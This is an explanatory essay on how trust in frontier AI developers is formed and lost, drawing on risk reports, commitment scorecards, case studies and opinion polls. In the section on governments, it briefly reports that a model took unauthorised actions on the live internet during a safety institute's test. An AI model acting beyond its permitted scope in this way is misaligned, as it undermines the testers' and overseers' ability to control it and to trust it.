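# How trust in AI developers affects governance and the pace of advanced AI development

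## What it means to trust an AI developer

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they know far more about those systems than anyone outside. They run most of the safety tests themselves and decide how much of the results to publish. The public, the companies' employees, governments and rival companies must decide how much to trust what these companies say. Those decisions affect which laws governments pass, whether employees raise concerns, and how fast each company thinks it must move to keep up with the others.

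Anthropic's September 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, shows the difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and test results, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model that acts against its makers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) had rated the same risk "very low" for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. The company said it had become less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating.

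An outsider has no obvious way to tell whether the risk is really "low". Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and looked at a different risk, whether the model could automate AI research. Apart from its own earlier work, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic gave it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said it had not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in the company's own policies.

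More access helps, but a developer can be right about its model and still give outsiders too little reason to believe it. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mostly on evidence from elsewhere, including its own later tests.

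Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat this as normal in the industry. Public documents, they argue, rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Publishing more would not fix this, because some details are legitimately confidential and many take an expert to interpret.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance, belief and monitoring (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). For organisations, the most useful definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and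 accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control what the other does.

On this definition, cooperation does not require trust. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate with those they distrust when an outside power will punish cheating. A government that lets a company sell a model only after government inspectors have tested it is cooperating with the company, but may trust it very little. Predictability is also not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the person who brings bad news. Everyone can predict the punishment, so nobody brings the boss bad news.

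Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and motives of another party that would justify depending on it. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a company may deserve trust for one task and not for another. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and one sign of it is a match between words and actions. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues added that trust also depends on the truster, because some people are more willing than others to trust a party they know nothing about.

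Their model describes one individual's trust in another inside an organisation, and applying it to companies takes some care because a company has no single character. Its safety researchers may be scrupulous while its executives are not, or the reverse, and an outsider usually deals with neither directly.

It also matters who or what is being trusted. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) warn against treating trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators as interchangeable. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) objects to the habit in technology policy of treating trustworthiness as a feature of the AI system, because this draws attention away from the corporation behind the system and the corporation's power over people exposed to its choices. The objection seems right for questions of governance, because even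 if a model passes every test this month, that does not show what its developer will do next year if a more profitable model fails one.

### How each ground can fail

A failure of ability came to light in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so anyone looking for suspicious exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts. The company then used another model to screen everything the contractors had written. After excluding its own teams' work and deliberate attack exercises, it was left with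 62 high-risk transcripts. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made other, unknown gaps more likely. Nothing in the account suggests bad intent, and the company had believed the filters were running.

Integrity is harder to illustrate. Before publishing the same August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that the company had redacted an informative incident in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and, The Next Web reports, published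 anyway. If the review was correct, that was a lapse in candour, though a mild one, since the company printed the criticism alongside the report and the reviewer was its own product.

The only available evidence on benevolence is an accusation. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced his resignation because he feared that the company and its chief rival, OpenAI, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon had seen one of the two companies from the inside, which gives the charge some weight. But motives cannot be observed directly, as a disabled filter can. A company that cared only about winning would develop AI quickly, and so might one that sincerely believed the world would be safer if it led.

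Most of these examples concern Anthropic, partly because it discloses more. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking developers by recorded failures would penalise the ones that report them.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than the general increase in trust that much discussion assumes is needed. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Wrongly refusing trust also does damage. O'Neill's example in *What makes a Good Auditor?* is parents who refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles.

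Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, describe trust in an AI system as calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. The term works equally well for companies. Calibrated trust in a developer can be high or low, depending on how trustworthy the developer is. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, criticize much research on attitudes to AI for looking for ways to raise trust without asking whether the systems deserve it.

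Matching trust to trustworthiness is difficult because only trust is easy to measure. Pollsters can ask people whether they trust a company, but nobody can rely on a company's own answer about whether it is trustworthy since, as O'Neill observes, the untrustworthy have to hide the fact to succeed. Other people's trust cannot replace the missing evidence either, because it may be misplaced. O'Neill advises judging whether a particular claim or promise deserves belief, rather than judging a whole profession or institution, and looking for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive that bears on that claim. For an AI developer, this means replacing "Is this company safe?" with questions such as "Did it run the test it describes, and would it have told us if the result had been bad?"

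### Developers and their promises

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as no more than a year behind the best models in performance.

AI developers make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for instance, lists work with METR and with government testing institutes in Britain and the United States. The most detailed promises are usually in a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do when they reach dangerous capabilities. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the results.

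The company that writes such a framework can also change it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Developers have also begun to face legal duties in addition to their voluntary ones. Anthropic also wrote a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to show how it meets its obligations under regimes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and a regulator oversees only this second document.

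### Who does the trusting

The four groups that must decide whether to trust developers have different information and different ways of acting on it.

Members of the public see the products, the press coverage and whatever the companies publish. By one measure, companies are publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on their openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index's criteria and the addition of new companies that year. Still, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise openness.

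People who lose trust in a developer can stop using its products, vote for politicians who promise to restrain it, or campaign, but they cannot opt out of the larger risks. Someone who has never used a chatbot would still be exposed to a weapon that somebody else built with a chatbot's help. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that where people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust. A developer therefore cannot infer from having a billion users that the public trusts it with those risks.

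Employees see far more than outsiders do, including which tests went badly and who argued for what. Senior people at Anthropic disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating in August, and outsiders learned of it only because the company published the AI-written review that mentioned the dispute. But no employee sees everything, as the eleven months of missing filters show. An employee who loses confidence in the company can object internally, resign, or become a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

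What governments can observe depends on the law and their own expertise. Some test models themselves. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledged that incident and another, and attributed them partly to "a failure of operational security". Of the four groups, governments can respond most strongly, because they can compel disclosure, impose fines or forbid a release. But they depend on developers for much of the information they need to use those powers well.

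Rival developers have the expertise to interpret a competitor's published results and study its released models, but they cannot see its security, plans or unreleased models. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only list possible reasons for holding it back: it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. A rival company also has to guess, with more at stake. If it distrusts other developers' promises of restraint, it may decide to race, or it may offer to slow down if they can all verify that the others have done so.

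### From record to response

People base their trust in an AI developer on its record of kept and broken promises, disclosures and accidents. If they distrust it, voters and officials may press for regulation, employees may speak out, and competitors may speed up or seek terms for slowing down. These responses can conflict, since a law that slows one developer does not reassure a government that expects a foreign rival to continue.

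Institutions can also reduce how much anyone has to take on trust. Outside inspection, legal protection for whistleblowers and company structures that make promises binding all make misconduct easier to detect or more heavily penalized. Mayer and colleagues argue that parties can cooperate without trusting each other when outside controls of this kind are in place. Some trust is still necessary, because somebody has to believe the inspector. O'Neill holds that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, since every guarantee ultimately rests on someone's word.

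## How a developer's record changes trust in it

Outsiders can often see whether an AI developer kept a promise. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much that should change their trust in the developer. The numbers in the example below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for any AI company.

### What a promise can reveal

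Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a developer is reliable, and the developer makes a costly promise, such as to hold back a profitable model until outside experts have tested it. Assume that reliable developers keep such promises 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time, because keeping a promise is sometimes convenient even for a company that doesn't care about its word.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers that look the same to the observer, 70 are reliable and 30 are unreliable. The promise is kept by 63 of the reliable developers and 15 of the unreliable ones. Since 63 of the 78 developers that keep the promise are reliable, seeing a developer keep it should raise the observer's confidence in that developer from 70% to 63/78, or 81%. Only seven of the 22 that break the promise are reliable, so seeing a developer break it should lower the observer's confidence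 to 7/22, or 32%.

The broken promise lowers the observer's confidence by 38 percentage points, and the kept one raises it by 11. This difference is fair to the developer because broken promises are rarer in the example. Weighted by likelihood, the fall and the rise cancel out, so the observer's expected confidence before the outcome is known is still 70%. Recovery is slow, though, because a developer that has fallen to 32% needs three kept promises of the same kind to get back above 70%.

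The size of each change in confidence depends on how likely reliable developers are to act that way compared with unreliable ones. A reliable developer is 1.8 times as likely as an unreliable one to keep the difficult promise (90% against 50%). For easy promises, the ratio is close to one. If the developer had promised only to publish a statement of its safety principles, perhaps 99% of reliable developers and 95% of unreliable ones would do it, and keeping the promise would raise the observer's confidence from 70% to 71%. Keeping ten such promises would raise it to about 78%, still less than keeping the one difficult promise would. Breaking an easy promise can still lower confidence sharply. Here 1% of reliable developers and 5% of unreliable ones break it, the same ratio as for breaking the difficult promise, so confidence again drops to 32%.

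The example assumes that the observer finds out what happened. If observers learn of only half of all broken promises, hearing of no breach should raise their confidence to 75% rather than 81%. Some promises also go untested for years. A developer that promises to stop if its models become too dangerous gives outsiders no evidence about its reliability until its models get close to that point.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

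The best-known psychological claim about how trust changes is that it builds slowly and a single mishap can destroy it, as Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most, and a local board with the authority to close the plant raised it the most.

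This asymmetry runs in the same direction as the arithmetic above, so it is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment cannot show whether people reacted by the right amount, because the plant was imaginary and its managers had no actual level of trustworthiness. Slovic also pointed out that bad events tend to be specific, like an accident or a lie, while good ones, like a day of safe reactor operation, are hard to pick out and usually go unreported.

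Later researchers asked whether Slovic had found a general fact about trust or a fact about nuclear power, which many people already disliked. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food industry. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad. In the nuclear survey, they also found the bad news more informative. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had the larger effect overall, but mainly because most of the public was already opposed. People with clear views on either side interpreted events in line with those views. Among people in the middle, bad news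 still had the larger effect.

Eiser and White found that the asymmetry between good and bad news can reverse. They told participants about six good and six bad events in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, and good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. In an older study, Eiser and others surveyed people shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and contacted them again afterwards. Opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's views before the accident still predicted their views after it.

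How people learn about a developer's record may also matter. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 286 Chinese students play a game in which they could take a small sure payment or gamble on a partner's fairness. When players learned about the partner from their own experience, unfair treatment reduced their willingness to gamble more than fair treatment increased it. When they were given a description instead, good and bad information had about equal effects. The first result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050), so it is weak evidence. If it holds, an employee whose manager has misled them may react more strongly than a member of the public who reads about it.

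The finding most relevant to AI developers is that admitting a mistake can limit the loss of trust. Eiser and White described managers who had judged a danger rightly or wrongly and had then been open about it or kept quiet. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted a serious miss, in this case a toxic leak that followed ignored signs of corrosion. Openly raising a false alarm increased trust more than openly raising a correct one. Eiser and White called these results preliminary and tested only single incidents. People may react differently to a company's twentieth disclosed failure than to its first.

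They also found that a good policy raised trust more than a single good deed. In one of their studies, on a scale from −3 to +3, good policies raised trust by 1.69 points and good events by 0.83. That makes some sense, since a policy covers many cases. But the participants were told about policies that the plant was actually following, while an AI developer's safety framework describes what the company will do later. People who give the framework the same credit are trusting an untested promise.

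None of these experiments involved AI companies, and most measured how people said they would react to invented news. Still, they give reasonable grounds to doubt that one scandal will turn everyone against a developer. A scandal would probably matter most to people without a settled opinion of the company. It might also lower trust in the company's rivals. In another of Eiser and White's studies, people trusted doctors in general less after one doctor wrongly judged a situation safe.

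### Scoring the promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having people attack the models before release to find weaknesses, protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

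Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the original text. A company got one point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had satisfied that indicator, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

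The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, meeting four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better. Some companies in the second group hardly develop their own models.

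Scores also varied a great deal by topic:

- **Marking AI-made audio and images.** The average was 92%, but half the companies made no such models and passed by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.
- **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws.** The average was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is a surprising place to find so little public evidence, since such a scheme works only if people know about it.
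- **Security of model weights.** Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores it describes fit 17%.
- **Sharing information.** All 16 companies belonged to a forum for doing this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving a federal testing institute access to their models.

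Every company satisfied the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities. Companies do that anyway to sell their models, so it is a good example of a promise that is easy to keep. No company satisfied the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology. Many indicators were too vague for anyone to say with confidence what would count as breaking them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

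The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be quite different from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company that guards its model weights well might have good security reasons to say nothing about it. A zero therefore means there is no public proof that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. A point does not show that the commitment changed anything, because the company may already have been doing the same thing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months.

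The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

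The table shows both sets of results. A dash means the company had not signed the White House commitments or the institute did not grade it.

| Company | White House commitments: share of indicators with public evidence, end of 2024 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | – |
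| Amazon | 67% | – |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| IBM | 53% | – |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | – |
| Cohere | 43% | – |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | – |
| Apple | 13% | – |
| Z.ai | – | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | – | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

Every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, on existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+. The institute says it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful, and that it often could not tell a company with poor practices from one that just disclosed little. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so failing to answer lowers a company's score directly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and for the first time since the index began, it did not respond to the survey.

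The graders' own views matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their model weights for anyone to use and modify. It argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a reasonable complaint about some indicators, but it does not explain why a company with open models would publish no safety framework. The index is probably more reliable for ranking companies than for measuring how safe any of them is, and for large gaps, such as Anthropic's lead over xAI, than for small ones.

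### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model so far, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three promises that this omission seemed to break. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to report on major new public releases, including safety test results. It had made a similar pledge under a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call on companies to be open about their risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in them.

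On April 2 a spokesperson told the reporters that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, and one governance expert called it "meager". In May the company said a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model, and in late June it published a longer document.

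In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. They accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also objected that the model card gave no real detail about outside testing. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose who its outside testers were and when they tested. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its promises. It told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

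Google and its critics disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the first version a "preview" and said the full report would come with the final version. The lawmakers have the better argument on this point, because a preview that the public can use exposes people to most of the same risks as a finished product, and exempting previews would let a developer delay its report indefinitely.

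How far the delay should lower trust is less clear. Publishing a report on time is a fairly easy promise for a company of Google's size to keep, so breaking it can be a bad sign, but careful organisations miss deadlines too. If reliable developers missed this one 3% of the time and unreliable ones 5%, the observer in the earlier example would fall only from 70% to 58%. An explanation of the delay would have helped outsiders judge which figures were closer to the truth, but "forthcoming" did not provide one. The episode is also better evidence about Google's reporting than about its testing. Google may well have run every test it said it had run, but for those first weeks outsiders had to rely on its word.

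Other developers did much the same that year. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. It then announced that it would not publish one for GPT-4.1, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and that other OpenAI models did better on many tests. Critics said that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. Lowering trust in Google alone would hold it to a stricter standard than its competitors.

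### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whether or not its competitors paused. The company removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar pledges, and that some of the four companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse its change.

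Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of these statements are conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company has offered to go first, and the proposals do not define what would start a pause or end it.

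There is a serious argument for such a condition. A company that stops alone gives up its position and may leave the most advanced work to less careful rivals, in which case the pause would badly hurt the company and make nobody safer. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise, and the word "unilateral" meant that it would stop even if they did not. Anthropic may have hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and found that they would not. If so, it did learn something, but the original promise had depended on a hope that the wording did not mention.

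In the terms of the earlier example, Anthropic did not break this promise, because it withdrew the promise before having to act on it. An open withdrawal is better than a secret breach because employees, governments and competitors know what to expect. Eiser and White's experiments also suggest that people punish openness much less than concealment. But after the withdrawal, outsiders will never find out whether Anthropic would have paused alone. If a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes difficult, it is committed only until it changes its mind.

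Four companies moved in the same direction. If both reliable and unreliable developers give up pledges to pause unilaterally when competition grows fierce, then giving one up does little to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI or Google. It does show that such a pledge is weak protection, whoever makes it. An observer could reasonably trust all of their pause promises less without ranking the companies differently.

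Anthropic has also kept at least one costly promise. The institute reports that the company lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is close to the promise in the example, and it should raise confidence that Anthropic will hold to those two limits. It is weaker evidence about how the military uses the model within them. When reporters asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

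### Bad faith or learning

People disagreed about how to interpret Anthropic's record even before it dropped the pause commitment. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long argument that the company was untrustworthy, based largely on statements by its leaders that he considered misleading or promises he considered broken. He expected people at Anthropic to have a detailed explanation for each item, but he wanted them to consider the items together and ask what kind of company would be most likely to produce such a record. He urged people considering jobs there outside safety research to weigh the evidence first, and asked existing staff to push for stronger governance or seriously consider stopping work on more capable AI.

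Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who still held shares in that company, agreed that some of Anthropic's conduct looked bad and that someone should collect the evidence in one place. But he objected to the verdict "untrustworthy", which he argued means little until the critic says what the company is being compared with: other AI developers, companies in general, or some stated rule of conduct. He said leaders of AI companies sometimes need to change their minds, and a critic should ask how much of the gap between their words and actions comes from that and how much from deceit. Ngo also found it hard to tell which of Samin's claims rested on evidence and which were inferences. To show that Anthropic was as focused on selling products as OpenAI, for instance, a critic would want to know how each company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time.

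Samin answered that a system with many parts can still deserve a simple description as a whole. Another participant thought the question of intent was a distraction. They said outsiders need to know whether the company will keep its commitments when it has a reason not to, and a record of broken commitments is evidence of whether it will, whatever the motives were.

Samin is right that weak evidence adds up. Suppose a developer has ten minor lapses, each only 1.2 times as likely to come from an unreliable developer as from a reliable one. One lapse would barely move the observer who started at 70%, but all ten would bring confidence down to about 27%. This calculation holds only if the lapses are independent and the list is a fair sample. Ten criticisms of a single decision can't be counted as ten pieces of evidence. And someone who sets out to collect a company's lapses will leave out the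 promises it kept, such as the refusal to the Pentagon, so the length of the list may mainly reflect how hard the critic looked.

Ngo's demand for a standard also helps in judging motive, because some facts are more likely if a company has learned something than if it never meant what it said. A company acting in good faith should be able to name something it did not know when it made the promise, and its revisions should sometimes tighten its commitments as well as loosen them. The evidence on the developers is mixed. Anthropic's current framework includes commitments to outside audits, and Google DeepMind has extended its own to cover manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company. But the pause pledges, which could have burdened the companies most, became weaker at all four companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military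 use between 2024 and 2026. A company that loosens its most burdensome promises while tightening easier ones is responding to the burden, whether or not it is sincere.

Whether Anthropic is "untrustworthy" then depends on the comparison. It ranks first among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, but gets a C+ on the graders' absolute standard. It has also fallen short of its own earlier promise to stop alone if it had to, and someone who took a job there or supported lighter regulation because of that promise has good reason to reconsider.

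## How much the public trusts AI developers

Most Americans have little confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and even more doubt that the government can regulate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. In the survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 67% had little or none in the US government's ability to regulate the use of AI effectively. Only 8% had quite a bit or a great deal of confidence in companies, and 5% in the government (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

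The overall share with low confidence in companies was also 59% in August 2024, but the parties have moved apart since then. Low confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Low confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, who are now the less confident party. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the current administration rather than the government's lasting ability to regulate AI.

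Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly this year, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup asks about businesses in general, so some people may have been thinking of companies that use AI, such as banks, rather than developers such as OpenAI. Pew's phrase "develop and use" has the same problem to a lesser degree.

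Answers about the pace of AI have been steadier. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll published on October 8 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, even though developers disclosed several serious safety failures between February and October.

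Public views of AI sometimes improve. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from the answers that pollsters offer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May and found that 9% thought AI did more good than harm. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and found that 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup had offered a middle answer, equal amounts of good and harm, which 52% chose. In all five surveys, negative views outnumbered positive ones. Roser left out polls that use panels anyone can join, because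 such panels can give badly biased results. The polling companies YouGov and Morning Consult use such panels, so their figures deserve more caution than Pew's.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked about an industry, a company or a product. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents Morning Consult's data on all three. In May, Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a "net trust" of −14, meaning that the share who trusted them was 14 points lower than the share who did not. The federal government scored −28. But Morning Consult also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing, and the average net trust for ten leading AI brands in April was +8.5. Americans seem to trust "AI companies" less than they trust particular AI brands.

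People in the United States trust ChatGPT more than OpenAI, the company that makes it. ChatGPT's net trust was +18, while OpenAI's was about +9.

Survey questions about leaders are especially easy to misread. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from November 13, asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. People who cannot name any of these leaders can still answer, perhaps from a general opinion of rich executives. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that few Americans are confident that technology leaders in general will act in the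 public's best interests.

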